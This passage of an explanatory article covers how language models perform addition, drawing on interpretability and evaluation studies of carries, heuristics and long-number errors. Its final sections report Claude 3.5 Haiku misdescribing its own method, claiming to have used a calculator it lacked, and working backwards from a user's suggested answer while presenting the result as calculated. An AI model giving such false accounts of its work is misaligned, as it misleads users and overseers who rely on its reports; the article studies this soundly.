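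The last-digit path uses a memorised table, with entries such as "6 and 9 give 5". Some step of this kind is unavoidable, because a unit that only adds a signal from each number can't respond to every pair with a given total and to no others. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those pairs between them supply the same four signals.

Nothing in the two paths corresponds to the carried 1 of the schoolbook method. The carry is unnecessary because the size path's estimate of 92 already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9. The model's method and the schoolbook method are therefore weakly but not strongly equivalent on this sum.

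Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. They therefore checked their main findings by intervening on the model itself.

### When partial rules amount to an algorithm

A bag of heuristics can also be an algorithm. Suppose we add two whole numbers by rounding each to the nearest multiple of 5, adding the rounded numbers, and choosing the closest number with the right last digit. For 33 + 43, the rounded sum is 80 and the last digit is 6, so we choose 76 because it is closer to 80 than 86 is. Rounding changes each number by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4 and the method always works. Each rule is partial, but together they cover every pair of whole numbers and combine in a fixed way, so they form an algorithm.

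The rules in real models cover the inputs less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of matching heuristics.

Models reuse the parts in unfamiliar settings, which is better evidence that the parts combine systematically. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was about to write the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998.

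Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of neurons in three Llama models that was shared across problems written in symbols, words and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. But a probe can already read the answer in those layers, so the copied activations may simply have contained the answer, and the result doesn't show that the neurons did the adding in both forms.

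The rounding method scales much worse than the schoolbook method to longer numbers. If a network stores the sums of rounded numbers in a table, it needs 441 entries for two-digit numbers and about 40 billion for six-digit numbers. The schoolbook method needs 200 entries at any length, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that has learned only the rounding table for two-digit numbers can add those perfectly and still have no way to add longer ones.

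### Tests on longer numbers

The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus" that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this problem to language models. The models tested added numbers of the lengths seen in training almost perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier research didn't remove the collapse, though some helped considerably.

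A gradual decline in accuracy on longer sums would mean something different from a collapse, because even a person who knows the schoolbook method will make mistakes in a hundred-digit sum. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already made noticeable errors at 20 digits.

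Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63 per cent of GPT-5's errors and about 90 per cent of the other two models' errors. In the first, the model lined the numbers up wrongly, as if it had shifted one of them sideways. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. In the second, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

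The carrying mistakes looked independent of one another, as they would if the models used a general method and occasionally slipped. A random hundred-digit sum has about 19 columns that add up to 9 or 10, so a model that got 1 per cent of those columns wrong and made no other mistakes would get about 83 per cent of such sums right. But a slip in looking up a column total should be as likely at 13 as at 10, and the errors clustered around the borderline between carrying and not carrying. This suggests that the models estimate whether a column is big enough to carry. The outputs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

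In the months task, Llama-3.1-8B can add correctly over a wider range of sums than it can convert to months. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent when the questions included sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of their interventions, the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it to a month.

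A method for adding numbers of any length needs a carry or an equivalent, which small networks can learn. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer trained on multiplication that represents the carry explicitly, at the spaces between digits. According to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) notes that specially formatted transformers have handled numbers two to three times as long as those in their training data, with high but imperfect accuracy. Its own agents, which aren't transformers, learned to add from numbers of at most three digits and made no errors at any length the researchers could test.

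Large models also contain information about carries. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), the activations of language models adding several numbers formed groups by the answer's digit, and each group separated by the incoming carry. It is less clear whether models use this information. Dalton (2026) found in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that probes could read the carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to swap a carry between two problems, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. This worked in 12.5 per cent of 64 test pairs with a trained map, and never worked when whole activations were copied. The model may store carries in a form that these methods miss, or it may not rely on them.

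### Asking the model how it added

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it computed the sum in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. Like the skilled catchers who misdescribed their own gaze, the model could do the task without being able to report how it did it.

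Lindsey and colleagues point out that the two abilities come from different parts of the training. The model learned to explain addition from texts written by people, who describe carrying. It learned to add through small adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method. The reply correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, so a reader can't tell from the text alone that the model used a different method.

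### Writing out the steps

The same model can also use the schoolbook method if it writes out the steps before answering. It then works more like the physicist than the fielder, with intermediate variables that anyone can read.

Written steps help because a model normally writes a number from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The sum 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000, so a model that answers at once has to settle every carry before it writes the first digit. A model that writes out the columns from the right can handle the carries one at a time. It still has to add the digits in each column, such as 6 and 9, and it may well get the 15 from the same memorised table. Some models can also run a program to do the sum. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run short programs, and that its remaining errors came from not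 using the program or from miscopying the result.

Dalton compared Olmo's immediate answers with those it gave after writing out the steps, at three successive stages of training, using sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points but gave the two earlier versions no reliable gain. The earlier versions did better when they received the final version's working in place of their own, so part of the improvement came from the content of the written steps.

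Dalton tested whether the final version used its written carries by blocking its attention to parts of its own working. Hiding only the line that applied a carry did little more harm than hiding a random line. Also hiding the line before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, changed the relevant digit more often than hiding a random pair of lines. The model apparently relies on the written carry but can recover it from either line. Hiding both lines also affected other digits, so the lost carry may not explain all of the damage.

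Dalton cites two 2026 studies, by Boppana and colleagues and by Scalena and colleagues, which found that models often don't need many of their written steps to reach the answer, although they need more of them on harder problems.

Lindsey and colleagues compared one case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working matched its computation with two in which it didn't. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it wrote. In one of the other cases, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

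In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model internally divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.
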